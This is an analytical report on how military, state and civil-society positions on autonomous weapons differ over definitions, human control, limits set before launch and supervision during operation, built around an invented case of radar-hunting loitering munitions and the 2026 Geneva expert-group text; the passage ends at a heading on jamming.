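# Autonomous weapons: where military and civil-society positions on control, predictability and accountability meet and part

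## What autonomous weapons are and who disagrees about them

An autonomous weapon can select and strike targets without further human action once a person has activated it. The term covers any weapon that works this way, including some missiles, drones and ship-mounted guns. It excludes remotely piloted drones, because a person still chooses what they hit. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that not all autonomous weapons rely on artificial intelligence. A weapon can select a target simply by comparing a radar signal with a stored list.

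Autonomous weapons have existed for decades. In the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone could find and attack radar transmitters on its own, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous weapons are already here* (2017) reported that most weapons with this ability were defensive systems under human supervision, and that loitering weapons like Harpy were the only offensive kind known to have it. The war in Ukraine has since brought newer ones. In February 2025, Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that can reportedly find, choose and attack a target with no radio link to an operator.

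Armed forces want these weapons to reliably do what commanders intend. Humanitarian and campaigning organisations want to prevent unlawful or uncontrolled attacks, and many want some of the weapons banned. Governments have argued over them in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In September 2026, their expert group adopted a non-binding set of elements for a possible instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that a review conference in November allowed two years to draft the instrument but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

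### Radar hunters in a box

Suppose an air force has to get its aircraft past an enemy's air defences. It knows that mobile radars are operating in a 10 km by 10 km square, but not exactly where. It sends a group of loitering munitions, small drones with a warhead that circle until they find a target and then fly into it. They are allowed to attack air-defence radars inside that square for two hours. The case is invented, but the munitions work essentially like Harpy, which Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, describes in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026).

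The work starts long before launch with the target profile, the stored description that sensor data must match for the weapon to treat something as a target. Intelligence staff collect recordings of the enemy's radars. Engineers reduce each recording to features that a receiver can measure, such as signal frequency, pulse length and the interval between pulses, and load the resulting library into the munitions. Someone also has to set how close a match must be before a munition may attack. By this stage people have already made one legal judgement, that they may lawfully destroy an active enemy air-defence radar.

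The crew then enters the corners of the box and the start and end of the two hours, and launches the munitions. This step, called activation, is the last human act the attack requires. The crew may keep a radio link to call off the attack, but the munitions can strike without one.

Inside the box, each munition circles while its receiver picks up radio emissions. The onboard computer measures every signal and compares it with the library. If the match falls below the threshold, the munition keeps circling. If it reaches the threshold, the computer classifies the source as a target, and because nobody has to confirm the result, classifying the source also selects it. The munition then dives on the source and explodes. If the radar stops transmitting during the dive, the munition breaks off, as Harpy does, and resumes circling. Any munition still in the air when the two hours run out disarms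 itself and comes down.

At launch, the crew knows the type of target, the area, the time window and the threshold. It does not know whether there will be one strike, several or none, or which radar the munitions will hit, where in the area or when. It also does not know whether the radar will be beside an empty field or a row of houses when the warhead goes off. The crew cannot be certain that the source will be an enemy radar, since a civilian transmitter or a decoy might give off a similar signal. Testing is needed to establish how often that would happen.

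People still do much of the selecting, even with a weapon of this sort. Sari argues that selection is a long process, which in NATO practice runs from political guidance about permissible kinds of target to the final identification of the object in the sights. With Harpy, people have chosen the category and built the library, while the weapon gathers the information, assesses the match and picks out the individual transmitter. A machine can also do more of the selecting, as with Rafael's SPICE-250, a guided bomb with a mode that matches camera images against learned features of a target type. Those features are only proxies for the facts that matter in law.

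A remotely piloted drone may contain just as much automation as an autonomous weapon without being one. As Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* explains, it can fly itself to the area while an operator watches the camera picture, identifies the target and decides to fire. If the drone were sent after the same radars, the operator would attack a specific vehicle at a known place and time, and might notice a bus parked next to it. Software that only proposes targets might analyse a week of signals and give an officer a list of probable radar sites, but the officer decides which sites to attack and therefore where any missile is sent. The distinction is clear in principle but weakens in practice if the officer approves every target without checking, and outsiders often cannot see what happened. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya attacking convoys and retreating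 fighters with no data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously, which the manufacturer disputes, according to Just Security.

### Four definitions and two test cases

The US Department of Defense has had a definition of autonomous weapons since 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), generally known as Directive 3000.09, counts a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it can "select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator. The definition also covers weapons that a crew can override, which the department calls operator-supervised autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon is one that people intend to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks is such a group, but a model of tank or "air-defence radars in the box" is not, so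 the munitions in the example count as autonomous.

The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that these categories depend on the operator's role, not on technical sophistication. A single weapon can therefore belong to two of them. In its statement *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), the US delegation in Geneva gave the example of a missile that can recognise tanks by itself. The missile is semi-autonomous if it is fired at a tank that the operator has identified, but autonomous if it is fired to loiter over an area and find a tank.

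The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based organisation that works for respect for the laws of war, focuses on what the user of an autonomous weapon does not know. Since 2021, its position has been that a person activates the weapon, which then strikes when information from its surroundings matches a generalised target profile. The user neither chooses nor knows the specific target, or the exact time or place of the strike. Read literally, this description also covers an ordinary mine, which explodes when something of the right weight or magnetism comes near. The Department of Defense excludes mines from its directive.

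China's 2022 working paper described a class of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons by five features: enough force to kill; no human intervention or control at any point in the task; no way to stop the weapon once it has started; indiscriminate killing, regardless of conditions and targets; and the ability to learn from its surroundings and develop beyond what people expected. Weapons that stay under human control and that people can suspend at any time would be acceptable, however automated. Few weapons that an army would want to buy have all five features, so a ban on that class would affect almost no existing weapons.

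The fourth definition, in paragraph 25 of the expert group's report, is the characterisation that opens the September 2026 elements. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described weapons and technological components that together "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Delegations argued over nearly every word of this in the last week. Much of the evidence of what they argued is in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of unofficial web transcripts produced by speech-recognition software. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that the secretariat had not checked them for accuracy.

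On the last evening, before the group adopted the paragraph, he put on record how the group had understood the text. According to the United Nations transcript, the words "is capable of" apply to the whole characterisation. The purpose a system was designed for does not matter, nor does its primary function; the group had considered proposals to use those terms and had not adopted them. A system falls outside the characterisation when the people planning or carrying out an attack have themselves determined the specific target or a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation they have identified. If they have only named a category and the system works out what to hit within it, the system still falls within the characterisation. Three days earlier, while the wording was still changing, Norway's delegate had given an example, also recorded in the United Nations transcript, in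 which one convoy of tanks on one road is a specific group but enemy fighters scattered over different parts of the battlefield are not.

A naval close-in gun is a useful test of how much design purpose matters. It is a radar-guided rapid-fire cannon that protects a ship against incoming missiles. These arrive within seconds, so in automatic mode the gun detects, tracks and fires without waiting for anyone. It fits the ICRC's description and falls within the chair's characterisation, under which it has the relevant capability and its defensive purpose is irrelevant. Most people, though, would call it a shield and would not have it in mind when they speak of killer robots. The Department of Defense classes it as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon but exempts this use from the senior review it requires for most other autonomous weapons. The gun is outside China's unacceptable class, if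 only because the crew can switch it off.

A "fire and forget" missile steers itself after launch, and some lock on to a target only in flight. The Department of Defense still counts such missiles as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make it as likely as possible that the seeker, when it switches on, will find only targets an operator selected. The result is the same under paragraph 25, but for a different reason. The missile may be capable of choosing a target, but the exclusion applies because the crew has already determined it.

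| Definition | Radar hunters in the box | Close-in gun in automatic mode | Guided missile fired at a chosen target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense directive | Autonomous | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Semi-autonomous |
| ICRC position | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not autonomous |
| China's 2022 paper | Not in the unacceptable class | Not in the unacceptable class | Not in the unacceptable class |
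| September 2026 elements | Inside | Inside | Outside, for that attack |

The US directive and paragraph 25 thus give similar answers about most attacks. They differ more over weapons that could choose targets but whose owners do not let them. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final call on each target. The Department of Defense considers a weapon handled this way semi-autonomous because that is how the department intends it to work. On the chair's reading, the weapon's capability places it within the definition, except in attacks where people really have chosen the target. This makes it harder to avoid the definition by relabelling a weapon. Just Security illustrates a gap in both texts with a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that scatters before the swarm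 arrives. Neither text makes clear whether the scattered tanks are still the group that the commander selected.

It is also unclear how much weight the chair's understanding will carry. No delegation contested it in the transcript of that session, and the ICRC, in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), had called the draft characterisation workable and principled. But the elements are not binding, and Turkey recorded that it regards paragraph 25 as descriptive and without prejudice to later understandings.

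Meeting a definition of an autonomous weapon does not make a system unlawful. The expert group worked with two tiers: prohibitions for some systems and limits on the use of the rest. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, already applies to all of them.

### The rules that already apply

*Distinction* obliges attackers to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Some objects are military objectives by nature, including missiles, tanks, warships and military radars, according to the ICRC. Others are military objectives only while they are used as such, like a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day. A stored profile of a military radar stays accurate for as long as the radar exists, but one of the bus would be wrong once it stopped carrying soldiers.

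*Proportionality* prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Both sides of the comparison depend on the particular target. A radar that covers the aircraft's route is worth more than one at the edge of the network, and a radar in a village square puts more people at risk than one on a hill. The crew in the example can only make this comparison for the box as a whole.

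*Precautions in attack* are the steps that planners and commanders must take to spare civilians. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires them to do everything feasible to verify that targets are military, and to choose means and methods of attack that reduce civilian harm. Not every military power has joined the protocol. Turkey, for example, told the expert group that it has not.

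Sari and the ICRC disagree about when an autonomous weapon's user must meet these duties. According to Sari, the ICRC holds that only people can judge whether an attack is lawful, and that they must do so at activation for every strike that could follow. It therefore wants tight limits on where and for how long the weapon can operate. Sari replies in the Lieber Institute article that verification applies to a specific object, and there is none yet at activation. Part of the duty must therefore wait until the weapon has detected something, and he reads the law as allowing a machine to carry out that part, provided the operator can anticipate how it will do so and account for it afterwards. He is persuasive on the timing, because no strike could happen unless something collected and compared information after launch. But this does not show that a signal match is an adequate legal check, and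 Sari himself accepts that proportionality judgements are widely thought to exceed what current systems can do.

*The protection of the wounded and surrendering* forbids attacking anyone who has clearly surrendered, or anyone whom wounds or sickness have made unable to fight and who does not go on fighting. It also forbids commanders from ordering that there be no survivors. A soldier's status can change within seconds, and recognising the change may require understanding a gesture in context. The munitions over the box detect only radio signals, so they would not respond to a white flag from a radar crew whose transmitter was still running.

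### The parties

Governments speak for their armed forces in Geneva, and they disagree widely. Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions and expects the weapons to reduce harm. It accepts human control but wants each state to decide what form that takes, as its delegate said in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the transcript of a preparatory meeting. Austria told the same meeting that humans must always remain in control and that the agreed text had fallen well short of its hopes. Singapore's delegate raised a practical concern in a United Nations transcript, arguing that a person could not intervene meaningfully while a weapon is operating against a missile that is seconds away. Israel objected to the phrase "human judgement and control" because readers might take it to mean continuous human control. Canada preferred the phrase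 but was prepared to give it up to reach agreement.

A state's alliances do not predict its position. When delegations debated whether to add "with lethal force" to paragraph 25, Greece supported the words, while its NATO allies Norway, Denmark, Belgium and Canada had doubts or preferred "force" alone. The United States and Russia both pressed for changes that weakened the final text, in Human Rights Watch's judgement (*UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing*, 2026).

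Armed forces share an interest in weapons that do what the commander intends. The Department of Defense defines failure as a loss of intended function, and it wants to reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives. It states explicitly that this does not mean the lowest possible risk. Much of this also serves civilians, since a munition that strays outside its assigned area endangers everyone. But carrying out the commander's intention does not always protect civilians, because a weapon could work exactly as intended in an attack that was unlawful from the start.

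States have given the ICRC a mandate, under the Geneva Conventions and the statutes of the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, to work for the faithful application of humanitarian law, and it deals with armies as well as victims. It proposes to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. It would restrict the others, including by limiting their targets to military objectives by nature, such as military radars. On one point it is closer to Israel and Singapore than its call for a treaty might suggest. In the same United Nations transcript, its delegate told the expert group that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself, but that people must control its effects in the circumstances of the specific attack.

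Campaigners ask for more. Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of civil-society groups that includes Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International. Campaigners usually call for "meaningful human control", which means that people have enough of a role to understand, limit and answer for an attack. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch expects police forces to use the weapons too, so it judges them by human rights law, which applies in peacetime as well as in war. Campaigners also often raise the question of responsibility. In *Box V* (2026), a statement to the expert group, Stop Killer Robots welcomed draft wording under which nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

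Yet the coalition wants to ban only autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to regulate the rest. Munitions that attack radars do not target people as such, although a radar usually has a crew. Whether campaigners could accept these munitions would depend mainly on how far the people who launch them can foresee and limit what they do over 100 square kilometres and two hours.

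## Human control before launch: limits on target, area and time

The radar-hunting munitions can complete the attack without further human action once the crew has launched them. The crew may be able to call them off by radio, but the link may fail or the enemy may jam it, so the only control the crew can count on is the settings it chose before launch. Governments meeting in Geneva broadly accept that people should set limits before launch. They disagree about what to call the human role, how much the wording commits a state to do, and whether anyone outside the armed forces may judge the limits.

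### Three formulas for the human role

The American formula came first. Since 2012, Directive 3000.09 has required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not specify those levels. *Human Responsibility Retained* (Lieber Institute, 2026), by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, explains that this is deliberate, because in the US view the right amount of judgement varies with the weapon, the mission and even the function within one weapon. A defensive system facing a drone attack may need less human input in the moment than a loitering munition over a city. A commander can also exercise that judgement early, by deciding where, when and against what to send the radar hunters, even though nobody will look at the radar before the warhead detonates.

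Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty article on reviewing new weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper on British policy. The paper called for such control over each individual attack. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the reasoning in a 2016 briefing for the organisation. They argued that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that someone who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, also lacks control in any substantial sense. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude this second case. By 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile were proposing a treaty "to ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions" of weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Majority call for a new ban treaty to retain human control* (2018). Australia,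 Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States opposed work on any new treaty, which was enough to block it because decisions required consensus.

The choice between "judgement" and "control" has practical consequences because a crew can exercise one without the other. Judgement is what a person does in reaching a decision, while control concerns whether events then follow that decision. If a crew carefully weighs the danger to civilians but its munitions drift out of the target area, it has exercised judgement without control. It has control without judgement if the munitions do exactly as ordered but nobody asked who lived in the area.

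The Geneva drafts use both "control" and "judgement". Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes a November 2024 version that treated human control and judgement as essential to the use and effects of these weapons. By December 2025, the expert group's draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combined the campaigners' noun, "control", with an adjective close to the American "appropriate". Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, includes the chair's background paper on the phrase in its collection *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025). According to its *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, delegations were still debating the phrase's meaning in September 2025. Article 36 could apparently accept a text without its own adjective, "meaningful". In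 *No reason to delay negotiations*, Minor (2024) told the group on the organisation's behalf that the chair's text was a good summary of the obligations needed to preserve meaningful human control.

In March 2026 the United States delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). "Care" matches the directive, which requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to do so with appropriate care. "Good faith" concerns the commander's honesty, so a commander who sincerely but carelessly believed that the box was empty might meet that part of the standard. Many delegations called the proposal insufficient.

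The United States objected in part that existing law does not mention control. Austria had already answered this, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, by pointing to Article 57(2) of Additional Protocol I and to Rule 19 in the ICRC's study of customary law. Rule 19 requires attackers to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This gives the idea of control some basis in law, though a duty to stop an attack that has visibly gone wrong is narrower than a duty to control one from the start. Austria also argued that states may create new concepts when weapons pose new problems, as they did for cluster munitions. Varella writes that Pakistan made a similar point in March, arguing that delegates should ask whether a safeguard meets today's challenges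 and should not reject it because the words are new.

### What changed in the last week

The July 2026 draft still had the full phrase and a list of measures under it, and its defenders expected opposition. The ICRC urged delegations to keep the level of detail in those measures. On 1 September, Human Rights Watch asked states to maintain the paragraph on the human role, among other elements (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026).

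The wording that emerged was "control and human judgment". Turkey's delegate used those words shortly before adoption, according to the United Nations transcript of the last day. The chair spoke of "such control and human judgment" when he presented the report a week later, according to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting. Neither speaker said "context-appropriate". The software once transcribed the phrase as "controlling human judgment", but a slip is unlikely because both speakers used the same word order.

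The change moves the word "human". A reader would naturally take "human judgement and control" to mean that both are human, but "control and human judgment" requires only the judgement to be. A state could then argue that software which keeps a munition within its set limits supplies the control. That reading would suit the United States, which had refused "human control", and Israel, which had objected to the earlier phrase. Human Rights Watch still says the adopted report affirms that compliance with international law requires both human control and human judgement.

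The December 2025 version also included a paragraph telling states to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The chair removed it and left the matter to future negotiations. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained on 3 September that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil both regretted the removal.

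The paragraphs on control went as a package to an informal session that evening. The meeting page of the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists recordings only for formal sessions, so the public record does not show who asked for which change. Austria later complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States had sought flexibility on human judgement. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots told Reuters that three years of work had been substantially diluted in the last hours.

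Some detail survived. The chair told the preparatory meeting that the elements specify how people exercise control and judgement and include measures for doing so. Those measures may add little, however. A commentator for the Lieber Institute concluded that the final report does little more than reiterate existing law.

### Six limits and how they fail

The December 2025 draft asked states to make sure that the people responsible could adequately anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including by restricting the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of strikes. It also dealt with nearby civilians and the chain of command that decides on a launch. Each limit lets a commander settle some legal question in advance, but can fail even when the weapon works perfectly.

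**Type of target.** The munitions' target profile covers only air-defence radars, so the commander can make one decision about distinction, that active enemy radars of this kind are lawful targets, and apply it to every match. The profile also gives the commander a rough idea of the military advantage of each strike. The limit fails if the profile also fits other things, such as an airport radar with similar pulses or a captured radar that friendly troops are now using. It also weakens as staff add to the library. If they add military radios, the commander's single decision has to cover command posts, supply trucks and legally protected army ambulances. The ICRC would confine targets to objects that are military by nature, but that restriction was no longer in the draft by July. Even with that restriction, a perfect profile would not show who is near the radar.

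**Area.** The commander does not know where the radar is, but can study everywhere it might be. One cautious method is to find the place in the box where a strike would harm civilians most, perhaps the square of the largest village. If the expected harm would not be excessive there, it is unlikely to be excessive elsewhere in the box, provided the radars are about equally valuable. If the harm would be excessive, the planners can exclude the village from the box or choose another weapon.

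Enlarging the box quickly makes it harder to assess. If each side doubles from 10 km to 20 km, the area grows from 100 to 400 square kilometres, and staff have four times as much ground to examine. Because the new box contains the old one, the worst place in it is at least as bad as before. But size alone is a poor measure of danger, since a thousand square kilometres of empty sea may hold fewer civilians than one street. The boundary is also only as reliable as the munition's position data. An enemy could feed it false satellite-navigation signals and draw it over a town while its computer still showed it inside the box.

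A time limit keeps the attack close to the moment when the commander's information was accurate. Suppose a reconnaissance flight has counted everyone in the target area just before launch. People outside can still walk in, and at 4 km an hour they cover 8 km in two hours. To know who could be in the area by the end of a two-hour attack, the commander would also need to know about everyone within 8 km of its edges. For a square target area with sides of length *s* and a walking distance of *r*, the total area to account for is *s*² + 4*sr* + π*r*².

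| Box | Time limit | Ground the crew would need to know about, including the box |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km by 10 km | 30 minutes | about 190 square kilometres |
| 10 km by 10 km | 2 hours | about 620 square kilometres |
| 20 km by 20 km | 2 hours | about 1,240 square kilometres |
| 20 km by 20 km | 4 hours | about 2,480 square kilometres |

These figures are for people on foot. Cars travelling at 40 km an hour could reach the original box within the two-hour limit from an area of more than 23,000 square kilometres, which is larger than Wales. A headcount at launch would not be enough, and the crew would have to rely on what it knew about roads, curfews and the direction in which people were fleeing. A timer also keeps running when circumstances change. If the air force cancels its raid after 20 minutes, most of the reason for destroying the radars has gone, but the munitions remain active for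 another 100 minutes.

Planners can pick an area with few civilians, warn residents to leave, or draw exclusion zones around places such as hospitals and camps. These steps matter for proportionality because they reduce the harm to civilians from a strike that hits its intended target. They depend on civilians being where the planners expect.

Suppose the village in the box is empty at launch. Forty minutes later, 200 people fleeing a battle stop there to rest, beside a truck whose radar has been off all morning. The crew switches on the radar and a munition attacks the truck. The attack kept to every setting, since the target was of the right type, inside the box and within the two hours. But the judgement about civilian harm, which was reasonable when the village was empty, was wrong once people had arrived. Whether the commander broke the law depends largely on what he or she could reasonably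 have expected. If the only road out of the battle ran through the village, the arrival of refugees was foreseeable, and the planners should have excluded the village or shortened the time.

**Number of strikes.** The crew caps the number of strikes by single-use munitions when it decides how many to launch. A gun or a reusable drone needs a limit in its software. The number matters to proportionality because each additional strike usually brings less military advantage. If three radars cover the aircraft's route, destroying those three opens it. A strike on a fourth radar elsewhere gains much less but endangers civilians just as much, and the munitions cannot distinguish that radar from the three covering the route.

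A cap also raises the question of what counts as one attack. If the launch of eight munitions is a single attack, the commander compares all the expected harm with all the expected advantage. The advantage of destroying seven radars on bare hills could then offset the harm from striking an eighth in a village square. If every strike is a separate attack, the commander has to weigh the harm from the strike in the square against the advantage of that strike alone. Article 36's original demand for control over individual attacks does not settle this for a weapon that makes several strikes from one activation. A cap also limits only the total, so all eight munitions could still dive on the same village.

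**Conditions for activation** are the facts that must hold before anyone may launch. An order might require reconnaissance less than an hour old, an updated signal library, confirmation that no friendly radar is operating in the permitted area, and a decision by an officer of a certain rank. The December draft called for a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations, especially those concerning the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. At this stage, somebody has to weigh the other five limits against one another. For instance, a longer flight may be acceptable over open sea, and more munitions may be acceptable if the area is small and empty.

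Crews can come to treat such conditions as a formality, particularly when they launch many times a day. The information behind the conditions can also be false. In its series *Hollow Control*, the Lieber Institute warns that a cyberattack could leave an operator making the right decision on corrupted information. An intruder who deleted a refugee camp from the crew's map would defeat the exclusion zone without tampering with the weapon.

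All six limits work only if the settings stay as the crew left them. The December draft therefore said that a weapon must not be able to significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning while in use.

### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed an account in 2018 of what makes control meaningful. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for systems made up of people and machines.

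The first condition, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. One way to check is to ask whether the outcome would change if a fact were different, such as if there had been a school beside the radar. The munition alone would still have attacked, because it detects only radio signals. But the planners are part of the system too. If they had drawn an exclusion zone around every school on the map, the munition would not have attacked a radar beside one of those schools, though it would still have attacked if a school bus had happened to stop beside a radar outside those zones. Limits set before launch make a simple machine respond to reasons it cannot detect, as long as the planners' information about the area remains accurate.

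The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and its possible effects, and to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. The crew in the example could easily fail to meet this condition. An engineer knows how the matching threshold behaves near civilian transmitters but has never heard of the village, while the commander, who knows the village, may not know that there is a threshold. Unless training or a briefing gives one person both kinds of knowledge, nobody has both understood the risk and chosen to take it.

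Neither condition requires a person to fire the weapon. The button-presser in Article 36's example fails the tracing condition, while unsupervised munitions might meet both conditions if their users had thoroughly studied the stretch of desert where they were used. Armed forces could take this as support for control through design and planning, and the ICRC as support for strict limits on where the weapon is used.

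Critics of the account ask whose reasons the system should track. An engineer, a commander and a defence minister may want different things, and civilians in the target area have reasons that none of them shares. In a 2020 paper on partly automated cars, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio tried to address this by ranking reasons according to how closely they bear on the system's behaviour. The ranking identifies whose reasons might count but provides no rule for choosing between them when they conflict. A related difficulty is that the account counts only relevant moral reasons. A weapon that faithfully carried out a commander's plan to attack a market would track that commander's reasons, so the account needs the laws of war, or some other standard, to exclude them and determine which reasons are relevant.

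Tracing also has a weakness, because a military can satisfy it on paper by appointing someone to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is held responsible for a system they had little control over. Requiring that person to understand the system guards against this only if somebody checks that they do. The account works better as a list of questions for planners than as a legal test, since tracking is a matter of degree and the theory doesn't specify how much is enough.

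### Limits by order or limits by treaty

Armed forces generally prefer to set these limits themselves. They set out the method in doctrine, teach crews in training what the weapon cannot do, and fix the area and time limits for each operation in its orders. A commander can then tighten the limits overnight if refugees start moving. Mako and Al-Thani, in the Lieber Institute article, list three arguments that recur in American statements: that existing law already requires human judgement about distinction, proportionality and precautions; that fixed standards would handicap forces whose enemies observe none; and that people remain responsible throughout, whatever the standard is called.

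The need for such limits is probably growing. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* says the war in Ukraine has left the requirement that a person approve every lethal strike "effectively dead", although it holds that commanders remain responsible for their operations. If that is right, choosing the settings at launch will often be a person's last chance to affect who is hit.

The case for flexibility is convincing on numerical limits, since no treaty could sensibly set the same maximum area for the North Atlantic and a suburb. But the December draft asked states to restrict the area, time and number of strikes and left the values to the context, so the US objection to a single fixed threshold does not apply to it. Directive 3000.09 similarly requires weapons to complete their engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop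 or ask an operator. Mako and Al-Thani also report the concern that "meaningful human control" could force operators into constant manual operation, but even the ICRC does not read the law as requiring that.

Turkey gave the fullest statement of the flexible reading, recorded in the United Nations transcript of the final day. It said that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Few in the room would have contested the second point, but the first has more effect. Turkey added that wherever "must" appears in the text, it reflects only the obligations that each state already has. On that reading, the same sentence could require more of Norway, which has joined Additional Protocol I, than of Turkey, which has not.

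Turkey also said that the paragraph on mission parameters does not rule out autonomous functions within limits that a human has authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". Autonomous navigation raises little concern if the weapon stays within its authorised area, but self-protection could undo the limit on targets. A drone authorised to attack radars and defend itself might also fire on whatever shot at it, without the commander having judged what that was or who was nearby. The risk depends largely on whether self-protection includes returning fire or only evading it, which the statement did not specify.

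The main weakness of limits set by order is that the people who set them can also relax them, usually in secret and under the pressure of war. Mako and Al-Thani cite reports that Israeli operators in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender targeting system proposed. Lavender generated suggestions for people to approve, so this is not direct evidence about limits on area and time, but it suggests how a standard of "appropriate" judgement can weaken when the volume of attacks rises. Mako and Al-Thani, who are broadly sympathetic to the American position, conclude that it needs minimum review procedures and stricter control requirements for high-risk functions to avoid becoming a formality.

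The ICRC wants its proposed limits in a legally binding instrument because it thinks existing law needs clarifying and strengthening for these weapons. The Stop Killer Robots coalition adds, in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), that people can be meaningfully accountable only if they have meaningful control. This claim is too strong as it stands, since a commander who launches a weapon knowing that nobody can control it is surely to blame for launching it. The claim is more plausible for the crew that followed every procedure and could not have foreseen the refugees.

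In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch joined Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots in calling for binding prohibitions and controls before the weapons become entrenched in military practice. But a rule that merely required some limit would achieve little, because a state could comply by allowing its munitions to operate for a month across an entire province. The December draft guarded against this by requiring limits that let those responsible adequately anticipate and control the effects. A commander who could not say who was likely to be in the province would fail that test, even if the order defined its borders precisely.

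"Adequately" is nearly as vague as "appropriate", so a treaty would not end the argument about how large a box may be, but it would let other states take part. A commander who answers only to national orders has to satisfy superiors, who may want the radars destroyed as much as the commander does. Under a binding rule, other states could also ask what the crew knew about the village and why it thought two hours was short enough. The rule would bind only states that joined, and Russia shows no sign of joining. The objection that unscrupulous enemies would ignore the rule is weaker than it sounds, because it applies equally to the ban on attacking civilians, which armed forces accept without waiting for every opponent to obey it.

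## Human supervision while the weapon operates

In the earlier example, the settings did not protect the 200 refugees who stopped to rest beside the silent radar truck. Someone watching the village might have saved them, but would have had to notice them, recognise the danger and get a command to the munition before it hit. Whether a supervisor can do that depends on what the weapon does while a response is pending and whether the response can reach it.

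### Approve, veto or let go

Armed forces supervise weapons in three ways. With a human "in the loop", the weapon finds a possible target and waits until a person approves the strike. A weapon that hunts radars, for example, would send its crew a camera picture and a signal match, then keep circling while it waited. It would need a radio link that could carry pictures to the crew and a command back at the moment of attack. The display would have to show the evidence as well as the computer's conclusion, because an operator can't check a map symbol labelled only "radar". The operator would also need training in what such a radar looks like and what the law allows, and enough time to examine the evidence.

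With a human "on the loop", the weapon attacks unless someone stops it. The Department of Defense says that operators of such a weapon must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This can be hard to do. If a munition starts its dive 2 km from the radar at 100 metres a second, it will hit in 20 seconds, so an operator who needs 15 seconds to check the target has five left to notice the dive and send the stop command. The display has to draw attention to that munition among several. Training is also harder, since the operator must recognise failures that may almost never happen.

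These two arrangements differ most when the operator does not respond, whether because of distraction, indecision or a jammed link. The strike then does not happen if it needs the operator's approval, but goes ahead if the operator only has a veto. Designers can make a munition break off its attack whenever it loses the link, but an enemy could then stop every attack with a jammer.

In the third arrangement, the human is "out of the loop" and nobody can intervene after launch. The weapon needs no link, display or operator time during the flight. Planners need more training instead, because they have to know in advance what the weapon will get wrong.

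### What jamming does to the link

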